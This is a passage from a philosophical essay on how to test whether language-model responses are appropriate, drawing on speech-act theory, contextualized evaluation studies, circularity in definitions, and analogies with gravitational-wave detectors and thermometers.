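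He grants that models can combine words in endlessly new ways, though he doubts that they express thoughts by doing so. He argues that their output is not stimulus-free, since a model always responds to an input with a likely continuation of it. He also thinks their replies are appropriate only in a functional sense. Developers tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of responses to make a model produce more of what users want, so a chatbot's replies serve a goal that somebody else set.

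The argument's weak step is to infer whether a reply is appropriate from what caused it. Carchidi follows the philosopher James McGilvray in holding that "appropriate" cannot mean "caused by the environment". That is right, since a man who drops a hammer on his foot in church may shout something inappropriate, even though its cause is obvious. But it does not follow that a reply caused by the environment is never appropriate. If a nurse and a chatbot wrote the widow the same letter, the wording would suit her equally well, even if she would rather have heard from the nurse. A reply can also serve a goal and still be appropriate, as a ticket clerk's answers do. Carchidi himself quotes a later formulation of Chomsky's, on which the other people in a conversation recognise a remark as appropriate and might have reacted in similar ways. Many of a chatbot's replies would meet that condition.

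Carchidi could answer that Descartes was testing for a mind, and that the way a speaker arrives at a remark is evidence about the mind behind it. This is a good answer for his purposes, but a checker who only wants to know whether a letter suits a widow can leave the question of minds aside. (The objection Carchidi does discuss is that models may pass the Turing test. He replies, among other things, that a machine in that test has no choice about taking part.)

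Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reach the opposite verdict in passing. They write that machines can now hold a conversation and so meet or surpass the criterion of being a rational user of words, "depending on how, and what exactly, one measures". That qualification probably explains the disagreement. They and Carchidi could agree that every reply in a transcript was sensible and still disagree about whether the machine had passed, because they use different success conditions.

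Carchidi also says that no theory lists every circumstance together with the utterances appropriate to it, and that looking for one may be futile. Philosophers have done better by taking one kind of utterance at a time and stating the conditions required for it to succeed.

### What it takes to make a promise

J. L. Austin began this project in lectures that he gave at Harvard in 1955, which appeared after his death as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He was interested in utterances that do something instead of describing something, such as "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" or "I promise to be there". It makes little sense to call these true or false, but they can go wrong. Austin listed what they need in order to go right, and philosophers now call these requirements felicity conditions. In brief:

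- There is an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances.
- The people and circumstances are appropriate for that procedure.
- Everyone carries out the procedure correctly.
- Everyone carries it out completely.
- The participants have whatever thoughts, feelings and intentions the procedure calls for.
- They afterwards behave accordingly.

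If one of the first four conditions fails, the speaker has not performed the act. For example, a passer-by who smashes a bottle against a ship and shouts a name has not named it. If one of the last two fails, the speaker has performed the act but abused the procedure, as when someone makes a promise he does not intend to keep.

Austin's second condition uses the word "appropriate", which is the word that needs explaining. This is harmless for ceremonies, because anyone can usually look up who may launch the ship or conduct the wedding. Condolences are harder, because the convention for offering them is loose and there is no record of who may say what to whom.

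John Searle gave the fullest treatment of a single case in *Speech Acts* (1969). Suppose that a speaker S utters a sentence T to a hearer H and thereby promises to do an act A. Searle proposed nine conditions, which he meant to be necessary and sufficient for a sincere promise without any defect. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. S and H can understand each other, and S is not joking or acting in a play.
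2. S expresses a proposition in uttering T.
3. The proposition is that S will do A in the future.
4. H would prefer S to do A, and S believes this.
5. It is not obvious to both of them that S will do A anyway.
6. S intends to do A.
7. S intends the utterance of T to put S under an obligation to do A.
8. S intends H to recognise this, and to do so because H knows what T means.
9. The rules of their language are such that it is correct and sincere to utter T exactly when the other conditions hold.

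Some of these conditions do help explain appropriateness. "I promise to tell your employer" is a threat if the hearer would hate it, even though the speaker says "promise", and the condition about the hearer's preference explains why. Searle's example for the condition about obviousness is a happily married man who promises his wife he will not desert her in the next week. The promise is likely to worry her more than comfort her, because it suggests there was some doubt.

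A checker could apply parts of this list without any sense of what is appropriate, for instance by asking the hearer what she would prefer. But the last two conditions mention what the sentence means and when it is correct to utter it, so a checker who applies them relies on judgements about meaning, and such judgements led to the difficulties with synonymy.

A bigger gap would remain even if every condition were easy to check. Suppose a doctor has just told a woman that her husband is dead, and the ward clerk says to her, "I promise I'll post his slippers to you by Friday." She understands him, and he is serious. His sentence is about something he will do. She would rather have the slippers than not, and he knows it. Neither takes it for granted that he would post them, because relatives normally have to collect a patient's belongings. He intends to post them and to bind himself to doing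 so, and he expects her to gather this from his words, which are ordinary English for making a promise. His promise is sincere and faultless by Searle's standard, but it is still the wrong thing to say.

Searle wanted to explain what a promise is, not when to make one, so this is no criticism of him. But a tester who wants to know whether the clerk speaks appropriately needs further conditions, and might require that the hearer has not just received terrible news. That would wrongly exclude the clerk's promise if the woman asks about the slippers herself, because she gave them to her husband on their honeymoon, and the promise is the kindest reply available. So the tester might make an exception for subjects that the hearer has raised. But she may be asking because she has not taken in what the doctor said, and then the promise may only help her to avoid it.

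Each of these amendments is sensible, but we can make them only by using the ability that the list was supposed to replace. We find the counterexamples, and work out how to handle them, by imagining the scene and noticing what would be appropriate.

### Painted leaves

Searle and Charles Travis both argued that the truth of what people say, and not just its politeness, depends on the occasion.

In "Literal Meaning" (1978), Searle imagined a cat and a mat touching as they float in outer space, far from any source of gravity. Nothing in the meaning of the sentence "The cat is on the mat" seems to determine whether the cat is on the mat or the mat is on the cat. Yet the sentence could be useful there. If astronauts kept seeing such pairs drift past their window, some appearing with the cat above the mat and others with the mat above the cat, one of them could truly report that this time the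 cat was on the mat.

Searle concluded that a sentence has definite truth conditions only against a background of assumptions, such as that there is an up and a down. He extended the point to orders. A man who asks for a hamburger with ketchup specifies little else, but he would rightly complain if the waiter brought one sealed inside a block of solid plastic. Adding "and not in plastic" to the meaning of the order would not help. Searle thought that such assumptions were endless, and that stating any one of them would rely on others.

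Travis's best-known example, from "Pragmatics" (1997), concerns a woman named Pia whose Japanese maple has russet leaves. She prefers green, so she paints them. She then looks at the tree and says "The leaves are green", and what she says is true. Later, a botanist telephones, looking for green leaves for a study of their chemistry. Pia says "The leaves are green" and offers them to her, and this time what she says seems to be false. The tree is in the same condition on both occasions, and the words have their usual meanings. If both verdicts are right, then even stating the colour of some leaves has no context-free success condition.

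Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore rejected this conclusion in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005). They held that only a small set of expressions, such as "I", "here", "now" and "that", contribute different things to the content of a sentence on different occasions. One of their tests is whether someone else can report a remark by repeating its words. If Pia says "I am tired", her neighbour cannot report this by saying "Pia said that I am tired." But the neighbour can report her remark about the leaves, in almost any setting, by saying "Pia said that the leaves are green." If "green" shifted as "I" does, such reports should often go wrong. So on their view the sentence has one stable content, that the leaves are green. By uttering it, Pia also asserts many other things, such as that the leaves would be of use to the botanist, and one of these may be what strikes us as false.

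The ease of reporting needs an explanation, and stable content is a natural one. But the test is not decisive, since a neighbour who knew about the paint and told the botanist only that Pia had said the leaves were green would not have reported her very well. The dispute also matters less to a tester than it may seem. Even if Cappelen and Lepore are right that "The leaves are green" is true exactly when the leaves are green, a checker still has to decide whether painted leaves are green, which they regard as a question about colour, not language. And if the task is to answer the botanist well, the checker must also consider everything else Pia conveys, which they agree varies with the occasion.

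### Making context an input

Writing the context into the input worked for dates of birth but only partly for the letter to the widow. To see why, we can add the context c to the query q and the response r, and write

success(q, c, r) = 1 if r is a good response to q in c, and 0 otherwise.

If q is "What colour are the leaves?" and r is "Green", the value is 1 when Pia is admiring her work and 0 when she is talking to the botanist. The two verdicts no longer conflict because the inputs differ.

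It then matters what c contains. It could be the entire situation, down to the weather and the history of the tree. There may well be a function that gives the right verdict for every such c, but nobody could write down even one of its inputs. In practice c can only be a selection of facts. Suppose that c₁ and c₂ are situations that differ only in some fact f, such as whether there is paint on the leaves. It is natural to call f relevant to q when

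success(q, c₁, r) ≠ success(q, c₂, r) for at least one response r.

This definition is reasonable, but it explains relevance in terms of success. Anyone using it to decide what to put in c must already know how the verdicts would differ.

A further rule, such as "Include whatever bears on the hearer's purpose", would not by itself pick out the relevant facts. To apply it, a tester has to know that paint bears on a botanist's study of leaf chemistry and that the botanist's shoe size does not. A second rule for deciding what bears on a purpose would raise the same problem, as would any rule for applying that one.

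This regress is endless only if every judgement has to rest on an explicit rule, and people do not appear to work that way. Leibo and colleagues borrow a story from the philosopher Peter Railton about Martha and Rick, two lecturers who chat on their way to teach. Martha is much more senior and Rick is coming up for promotion, but it does not occur to either of them to mention the promotion. They are thinking about overheated lecture halls, not about what would be proper to say. In another of Railton's stories, Martha is stranded overnight in Dallas and, without a second thought, rings an old friend who lives there. In Tokyo, she would have hesitated to ring Kisho, a former exchange student, because she would not know whether an unexpected call was polite, whether he would feel obliged to entertain her, or whether his partner, if he had one, would mind. She would deliberate in this case, but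 she would get stuck because she doesn't know which facts matter in Japan, and more reasoning would not tell her.

For a competent speaker, then, the regress stops at an ability to notice what matters. Whatever enables Martha to speak appropriately in Dallas presumably has a finite description, since people have finite brains and learn to do this in a finite time. The endless variety of situations doesn't rule this out, because a finite description can cover infinitely many cases, as two short rules do for sums. But that description may not be a list of conditions that another person could read and apply.

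The linguist Mark Baker, whose work Carchidi discusses, gives one reason to doubt that a list of conditions can capture appropriate speech. He argues that we judge whether a remark is appropriate by abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Such an inference can draw on anything we know, so it is hard to say beforehand which beliefs it will need. Baker took this as a sign that appropriate speech might be beyond computation, which seems too strong. As Carchidi acknowledges, research on getting computers to do abduction has made progress, though efficiency remains an obstacle, and a program that found good explanations most of the time might judge appropriateness as well as people do.

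A closely related difficulty in artificial intelligence is the frame problem, which is roughly how a system can tell what is relevant without checking everything it knows. Leibo and colleagues say that it "does not apply" to systems built on language models. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray telephones. A large literature assumed that designers would struggle to specify such common-sense constraints. A language model already contains the information that people are more likely to want their telephones back than their wrappers, and a user can just tell it to behave as a human cleaner would.

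This example does not show how often models overlook a relevant fact, but it makes it plausible that a finite program can select relevant facts without anyone having listed them. That would avoid the endless regress. It would not give the tester an independent condition, because a program that correctly mentions the paint to the botanist is using the ability being tested, just as a person would be.

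### What judges do with more context

Researchers can measure how much the missing context matters in practice. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort 3,580 queries from five collections that developers use to compare language models. The model labelled 76 per cent as open-ended, 19 per cent as subjective and 18 per cent as lacking essential information, with some queries getting more than one label. Only 27 per cent called for a specific, short answer.

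The researchers represented context as follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might include the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes." Three language models all classified 1,881 of the queries as needing context. The researchers had the models write follow-up questions for these queries and kept the ones that all three rated as important, about nine per query.

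Judges then chose between two models' responses to the same query. In one arrangement nobody received the context, in another only the judges did, and in the third both the judges and the models did. For each of three pairs of models in each arrangement, three people judged each of 100 examples, giving 2,700 human ratings. Five language models also served as judges.

Context made the judges agree more, though the effect on people was modest. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of judges who sided with the majority, so a two-to-one split on every example would give 67 per cent. Without context, agreement among people was 66–71 per cent, depending on the pair. It rose to 71–75 per cent when the judges had the context, and to 74–76 per cent when the models had it too. Only one of these six increases was statistically significant. Agreement among the model judges rose by 3–11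 percentage points, all significant increases.

The setup where only the judges have the context is the most informative about success conditions, because the models still write their responses without it. The table shows the percentage of examples each model won, and the rest were ties.

| Models compared | People, no context | People, with context | Model judges, no context | Model judges, with context |
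|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini-1.5-Flash | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet / Llama-3.1-405B | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 |
| Gemma-2-27B / Jamba-1.5-Large | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 |

The model judges changed their overall preference for all three pairs, although they initially had almost no preference between Claude and Llama, while the human judges did not change theirs for any pair. When the models being judged also received the context, people's preferences reversed for two pairs. But the responses had changed too, so these reversals may only show which models are better at following instructions.

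Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the model judges were checking whether each response satisfied the stated context item by item, which would exaggerate small differences. People more often called a tie when both responses did well enough. If so, the added context partly turned a judgement of fit into a checklist for the model judges. There is some sign that checklists make for agreement. When one response satisfied more of the follow-up items than the other, agreement was between 77 and 83 per cent. (The paper presents these as human judgements, but the baseline figures printed beside them are those of the model judges, so it is unclear whose agreement they measure.)

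The context also led both human and model judges to cite surface features such as style and length less often in their reasons, and relevance and correctness more often. This is probably an improvement, since a judge who doesn't know whether the reader has high blood pressure can judge little except how well the answer reads.

None of this removes the need to select the relevant facts, because the three language models had already selected them. When 251 people checked the follow-up questions for a sample of 154 queries, with three people to each query, the majority thought that about 76 per cent of the questions were important. The majority would apparently have left out nearly a quarter of the facts in c, and we don't know what they would have added.

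A response to a question that says nothing about the reader also seems to suit some readers better than others, and a judge without context may not notice. The researchers had Gemini-1.5-Pro, a Google model, rate how relevant GPT-4o's ordinary responses would be to different sorts of reader. The ratings were higher for Western readers, people on middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults than for other groups. On only 25 queries for each attribute, Gemini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is weak.

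### Norms in place of conditions

Leibo and colleagues explain appropriateness by how people treat one another's behaviour, rather than by what a fitting utterance must be like. They define a sanction as an utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval, so both a raised eyebrow and a fine can be sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, one that holds among strangers across a large group, encourages it or discourages the alternative.

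Some norms are explicit: people can state them as rules, as they do with laws and proverbs. Others are implicit. For example, members of a culture agree about who is standing too close in a conversation, but they could not state the right distance in words that everyone would accept. This account therefore predicts that there will be no list of conditions for much of what people say to each other.

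Norms can make the same words fine from one person and wrong from another. A man may tell a joke at his own father's expense, but a friend who agrees too warmly that the father is dreadful may have broken a norm, because people tend to allow criticism of one's own father but not of someone else's. Norms are also arbitrary, in the sense that a community could have settled on different ones, much as it could have used a different word for "leaf". They can change quickly too, so even a complete list of conditions would need regular revision. In an experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, once a minority with its own convention reached about 25 per cent of a group, the whole group adopted that convention.

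To model how a person decides what to say, they adapt three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? In their simulations, a language model answers each question in turn and then acts on the last answer. The questions can be so brief and general only because the third leaves the whole difficulty unresolved, much as the word "appropriate" does in Austin's second condition.

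They also describe an easy way to supply some of the context. A phone might have one icon for technical support and another for comedy writing, with the same language model behind both. A user who opens the comedy app has shown which norms he expects, so he has little reason to object to a joke. This works well where a few broad settings cover most of what matters, but opening an app for condolence letters would not reveal that a particular widow is a nurse who dislikes euphemisms.

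As a success condition, the account has an advantage over Austin's and Searle's because it explains what makes a remark inappropriate without using that word or a near equivalent. A checker only has to observe whether people discourage remarks of that kind. To do this, the checker must recognise approval and disapproval, much as Carnap's linguist had to recognise when Karl said yes and no. According to research that Leibo and colleagues cite, members of one society mostly agree about what counts as an expression of disapproval, even when they disagree about whether it was deserved. This agreement does not extend to people from more distant cultures. Convention often determines which actions count as sanctions, so an outsider may not recognise even a severe rebuke. The checker therefore needs some knowledge of the culture, but much less than it would need to predict what will give offence.

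The account works best for norms among strangers, where many people have reacted to many similar remarks. Leibo and colleagues treat friends and family separately, because what is appropriate between them depends on their particular history, such as whose turn it is to pay for dinner. A letter to a widow falls between the two. Strangers write such letters often enough for there to be norms about them, but a good one also responds to her circumstances, and nobody has a record of how people react to letters in exactly those circumstances. Her own reaction may not be visible either, because she will probably never mention wording that is slightly wrong.

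## When does a check beg the question?

Anyone who grades letters of condolence needs some of the same sense of what is appropriate as the people who write them. Such grading could be called circular in two senses. A definition is circular if it uses the notion it defines, and a justification is circular if it relies on what it is supposed to support. A circular definition can still be useful for gathering good evidence.

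### Circular definitions

On a simple account of colour, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. The word "red" appears on both sides, so the account can't explain red to someone who has no idea what it is. But even a colour-blind investigator could use it to find out whether a particular tomato is red, by showing the tomato to some normal people in daylight and asking them.

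Humberstone (1997), in *Two Types of Circularity*, distinguished two faults an account can have. It is analytically circular if it uses a concept in stating the conditions under which that concept applies. It is inferentially circular if we must already know whether the concept applies to find out whether those conditions hold. The account of red is analytically circular, but the colour-blind investigator can still use it to learn which things are red.

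One of Humberstone's examples is the view that memory makes someone the same person over time. On this view, a woman is the girl who broke a certain window in 1990 if she remembers breaking it. People sometimes seem to remember things they never did, so the memory has to be genuine. But a memory of breaking the window is genuine only if the person who has it broke the window. We would therefore need to know whether the woman is that girl before we could apply the account, even though the account never mentions identity. Quine similarly complained that a tester had to know which statements were true by virtue of meaning before using the substitution test with "necessarily".

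Burgess (2008), in *When is circularity in definitions benign?*, argued that Humberstone's criterion is too demanding, because even the circular definitions most people consider harmless fail it if we ask what would make it true that the concept applies. He proposed looking instead at the inferences we actually use, which only have to entitle us to assert that the concept applies. For example, daylight may count as a normal condition partly because red things look red in it, but someone who takes a tomato to the window can call it red without settling whether this is so.

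We could likewise say that two expressions are synonymous when competent speakers treat them as having the same meaning. An investigator who counts people as competent only when they recognise synonyms must already know which expressions are synonymous. He does not need to know this if he instead asks people who grew up speaking English, though some of them will make mistakes.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023) defines language understanding in a way that is openly circular in the analytic sense. Under this definition, a system understands language under a given condition, such as a particular task or kind of text, if and only if an average observer who sees its test results thinks the probability that it understands language under that condition is above some threshold. We can apply this definition by showing people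 the results and asking how convinced they are.

The definition's weakness is that it leaves no room for a confident observer to be mistaken. If the test is misleading and the observers do not realise this, they may be very confident, and then the system understands language by definition. Most of us would rather say that the observers were wrong. Sugawara and Tsugita mean to describe how people come to know that a system understands, and they leave it to those who use a test to decide what understanding is. The definition is reasonable for that purpose, but it is a poor success condition.

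Whether circularity matters also depends on what the account is for. Rosanna Keefe discusses this general question in *When Does Circularity Matter?* (2002). An account of synonymy that mentions synonymy is useless to someone who, like Quine, wants to explain it in other terms, but an examiner may accept it if it helps her sort good answers from bad ones.

### When a doubt extends to the checker

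A chess master can examine chess players, much as a French speaker can examine pupils in French. If a club secretary doubts that a new member plays well, the master's opinion gives him a reason to change his mind.

Suppose, though, that the new member always plays an opening from an old handbook, and the secretary specifically suspects that this opening loses against good play. If the master learned chess from the same handbook, she would probably approve of the opening whether or not it was sound. The secretary's doubt about the new member then applies equally to the master, so her approval begs the question. But she would still notice if the new member left his queen undefended, so her opinion on that is as reliable as before.

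So a check may beg the question against one doubt and not against another. Mckeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, similarly treats begging the question as a defect in how someone uses an argument and doubts that it is a fault in the inference itself. A check that relies on the ability under test can therefore still give a doubter a separate reason to accept its verdict, unless the doubt applies to the checker as well as the candidate.

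Some doubts extend to every possible checker. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) considers someone who asks whether sense perception is reliable. We might collect many beliefs that people formed by looking, find that 97 per cent were true, and conclude that perception is reliable. But to find out whether there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, somebody has to look out of the window, or at a photograph, or at an instrument that reads the photograph. The conclusion is not among the premises, but we have to trust perception in practice to accept them. Alston called this epistemic circularity.

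Alston argued that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose someone is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her when it looks that way and she has no reason to think otherwise. She then does not need to show that perception is reliable before forming that belief, and she can use many such beliefs as evidence that perception is reliable. Alston defended the supposition by arguing that rejecting it leads to a regress. If she also needed a justified belief that her way of forming beliefs was reliable, that requirement would be added to the conditions for justification. It would then be arbitrary not to require a further justified belief about this larger set of conditions, and so on without end.

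Someone who distrusted perception would reject the argument's premises, so it would not persuade him. Alston thought it could still reassure someone who relies on her senses every day but cannot see what justifies relying on them. Most people who wonder about linguistic judgements are in a similar position. They can tell that "The patient died" and "The patient recovered" differ in meaning, but they wonder how anyone could prove it.

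Alston's argument may seem to allow too much, since a fortune-teller could also check her cards by consulting her cards. His goldfinch example suggests part of the reply. A check is useful only if a bad answer is less likely to pass it than a good one. A second look may show that the goldfinch at the window is really a greenfinch, so it is some check on the first look. An examiner who marks the same essays again after a month, without seeing her earlier marks, may likewise disagree with herself. If she compares her marks only with those same marks, she will always find agreement, however bad they are.

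### What shared errors cost

The likelihood ratio measures this difference:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | good answer) / P(pass | bad answer)

The numerator is the probability that a good answer passes, and the denominator is the probability that a bad one does. When an answer passes, the tester multiplies her earlier odds that it was good by this ratio.

Suppose that good answers pass 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 10 per cent. The ratio is 9, so if a tester starts with even odds that an answer is good and it passes, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 per cent.

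Now suppose that the checker is prone to some of the candidate's own errors. Let s be the proportion of the candidate's bad answers that the checker would also think were right. She passes 90 per cent of these, just as she does good answers, and 10 per cent of the other bad answers. Then

P(pass | bad answer) = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

| Errors the checker shares | Bad answers that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a passed answer is good, from even odds |
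|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| A quarter | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Half | 50% | 1.8 | 64% |
| Three quarters | 70% | 1.3 | 56% |
| All | 90% | 1 | 50% |

If the checker shares even a quarter of the errors, the ratio falls from 9 to 3, and if it shares all of them, a pass provides no evidence.

Shared errors weaken the evidence from a fail less than the evidence from a pass. When the checker shares half the errors, good answers fail 10 per cent of the time and bad ones 50 per cent. A fail then reduces the probability that an answer is good from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if she shared none. If the master objects to a move, the secretary should take the objection seriously even if the master and the new member read the same book.

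The model is crude because it assumes that every answer is either good or bad, whereas one letter of condolence may be only slightly better than another. It also assumes that the error rates are known. Suppose a tester knows only that a checker passed 70 per cent of a set of answers. Half of the answers may have been good, with the checker sharing half the candidate's errors (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70), or three quarters may have been good, with the checker sharing none (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70). To tell these cases apart, the tester needs some other way of identifying bad answers, although agreement between several judges can sometimes help to estimate the rates.

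Above all, the model does not define "good answer". If we define a good answer as one that this checker passes, she is infallible by definition, and we have learned nothing about her. If we define it in some other way, the probabilities are about something she could get wrong, but we still have to say what that is. The ratio measures how much harm a shared error does, assuming there are errors.

### Detectors for gravitational waves

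Scientists can face the same difficulty when they build an instrument to detect something that nobody has detected before. They can't tell whether the instrument works without knowing the correct result, which they can learn only from a working instrument. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He held that no formal criterion breaks the circle, and that scientists escape it by negotiation, which depends partly on their careers and interests.

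Collins's main example was Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, the radiation that general relativity says accelerating masses produce. Weber used a large metal bar that was meant to vibrate when a wave struck it. Six other experiments found nothing. Collins argued that the results alone did not force physicists to conclude that Weber was wrong. They could have concluded instead that his critics had built worse detectors.

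In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the critics had good reasons to choose it. They put acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and showed that they could detect the pulses, which Weber's method of analysis could not do. When the critics used his method on their own data, in case their usual one was at fault, they still found no waves. Weber also admitted a programming error that had produced false signals, and he had reported simultaneous signals from two detectors when the recordings were four hours apart.

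Franklin's case against Weber is strong, mainly because of the pulses, which the physicists knew were there without having to agree about gravitational waves. Collins objected that an acoustic pulse only stands in for a wave, so a detector might respond to one and miss the other. That is fair, but the pulses still showed that one method could miss signals that another could find. Franklin says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is not typical, because in most experiments the substitute signal is clearly adequate.

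Collins also described an easier case. A scientist named Harrison had great trouble building a copy of a laser, despite his experience and expert contacts. But everyone agreed that a working laser could vaporise concrete, so he could always tell whether he had succeeded. In their 2016 paper, *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*, Franklin and Collins quote Collins's remark that in this case "the circle was readily broken". They still disagree about Weber, mainly over historical method and what the people involved intended, but both now agree that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component.

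A language tester can copy Weber's critics by planting errors. She might change "passed away" to "kicked the bucket" in half of a set of good condolence letters and see which letters a checker passes. The pass rate for the altered letters estimates P(pass | bad answer) for a kind of bad answer that hardly anyone would defend. Collins's objection applies with more force here, because planted errors must be obvious for everyone to agree that they are errors. A checker who catches all of them may still miss a euphemism that a particular widow would dislike.

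### Thermometers without a true temperature

Thermometers are a more encouraging example because scientists managed without true temperatures to check them against. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, an investigator would have to compare its volume with the true temperature, which only a reliable thermometer could supply.

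They began with sensation. People could feel that boiling water was hotter than a warm bath, so they had reason to trust a tube of liquid that stood higher in the boiling water, even if it had no scale. They could then use the tube to correct their senses. If someone has had one hand in hot water and the other in cold, lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the liquid in the tube stands at only one height. It made sense to trust the tube over the hands because it agreed with sensation in most clear cases and was more consistent.

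A numerical temperature scale required fixed points, and even the boiling point of water was hard to fix. An eighteenth-century thermometer by George Adams marked two boiling points, 204 degrees Fahrenheit for water beginning to boil and 212 for water boiling vigorously. Investigators found that steam gave a steadier reading. They didn't need a reliable scale to see this, because they only had to check that the liquid in the tube stayed in the same place.

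In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without assuming that any was correct. He required instruments of the same type to agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at the fixed points but differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air inside, so he preferred them. The air thermometers might all have been wrong in the same way, but the disagreement among the mercury ones was a good reason to reject them as a standard. Lord Kelvin later defined temperature from a theory of heat, and scientists used his definition to make small corrections to the air thermometer.

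At each stage the investigators used a standard they knew was imperfect to build a better one, then used the better one to correct the first. The theory of heat also depended on measurements by the thermometers it helped to correct. Such mutual support need not be a problem. Norton (2020), in *Circularity*, argues that circles are inevitable once we look at enough relations of inductive support.

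Language testing has some of the same advantages. Competent speakers judge many clear cases well and can correct themselves. Someone who thinks that "big" and "large" are always interchangeable may change her mind after comparing "my big sister" with "my large sister". A tester can also copy Regnault and reject inconsistent checkers. Suppose a checker judges that, in the same context, A is strictly synonymous with B and B with C, but A is not strictly synonymous with C. Even a tester who doesn't understand A, B or C can tell that at least one of these verdicts is wrong.

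The fixed points are less useful, however. An expression certainly means the same as itself, and "died" certainly differs in meaning from "recovered", but there is no scale between these cases like the degrees between ice and steam. There is also no theory of appropriateness that could do what Kelvin's theory did. When a gas thermometer's readings differ from what the theory of heat predicts, physicists can often calculate the correction, but nobody can calculate how much a letter to a nurse should differ from a letter to a teacher.

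The standard can also change during the measurement. A polite phrase can become offensive when enough people find it so, whereas steam does not get hotter because people change their minds about it. Air and mercury thermometers also give largely separate evidence, but people learn their language from one another, and language models learn it from what people write. If two human judges agree, they may both have picked up the same mistake.

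### Agreement between different tests

Psychologists have long had to measure abilities they cannot observe directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In their view, a theory predicts how scores should relate to other abilities, to other tests and to changes in the situation, and the evidence for a test's validity comes from many such predictions. They did not expect a single correct answer or a perfect definition to settle whether a test is valid.

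*Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) applies this approach to language. A test has face validity if it seems to measure the right thing. Answering questions about a text seems to test language understanding, but counting the letter o's in it does not. A test has ecological validity if it resembles the situations in which people normally use the ability, and convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests meant to measure the same thing. Schlangen complains that tests of language understanding for computers rely mostly on face validity, and that even large collections of tests are vague about what the underlying ability is.

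He also observes that a language examination usually tests someone who already uses language every day. An examiner of French can assume that a pupil already knows, in some language, how to ask for things, understand a joke and notice when someone has misunderstood. A program has no such background, so an examination that is adequate for the pupil may be weak evidence about the program, even if the same examiner marks both fairly.

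Sugawara and Tsugita break the case for a test into six steps, following the educational psychologist Michael Kane. Its designers have to show that:

- the questions cover the skills in question;
- the scoring reflects those skills;
- the scores would be similar on comparable questions;
- the skills explain the scores;
- people or programs that do well also do well on related tasks;
- the results are useful for the purpose at hand, without harmful social effects.

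They apply this to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Other researchers had found that scores fell sharply when the texts came from newspapers or product reviews, and that adding an irrelevant sentence could lead systems to give wrong answers. These findings do not depend on a new definition of reading comprehension. We only need to know that an irrelevant sentence should not change the answer, which is easier to judge than whether a system understands.

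These tests can be useful even if nobody knows the correct answers. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, borrow them from economists who ask people how much they would pay for things that are not for sale, such as cleaner rivers. They gave six language models a published survey about water quality and asked each model to advise a household whether to vote for an improvement that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax. The models cast 16,200 votes in total.

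There is no correct figure for what the improvement is worth to the household, but economic theory predicts that support will fall as the tax rises. At a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed this test by voting yes in all 600 of its first-round votes. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 per cent of the time when the tax was $3,000. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never or rarely voted yes at that tax, and they passed every other test of this sort that the researchers could score. For instance, they never valued an improvement to the whole region less than the same improvement to the local area within it.

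A tester could make similar predictions about language. A letter to a widow should be gentler than an entry in a medical chart, and changing the day of the week in the request should not make the letter less gentle. These predictions still depend on linguistic competence, because someone has to judge what is gentle and what is relevant. But they require less of it than grading a letter does, and people who disagree about the best letter may still accept them.

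Alexander and Kling stress that passing such tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct. The two newest models passed, yet they valued the improvements at about four and six times what people did on average. They may have followed a simple rule, such as spending a fixed share of income, instead of weighing the options. Claude Haiku may have failed simply because the prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and the researchers had not yet tried the opposite order.

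Comparing different measures can reveal faults that are not apparent from one alone. Claude Haiku had always voted yes when the tax was $3,000. But when Alexander and Kling asked it for the largest acceptable tax, for a household with a somewhat higher income than in the votes, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. At least one of the two formats must be a bad guide to what the model would recommend. Two ways of estimating a value from the votes mostly agreed, but the researchers regard this as only weak support because both used the same votes.

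Agreement is stronger evidence when the tests could have gone wrong in different ways. The philosopher Ian Hacking made this point about microscopes. Biologists see the same pattern of dots in cells with light microscopes and electron microscopes, which work on different principles. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

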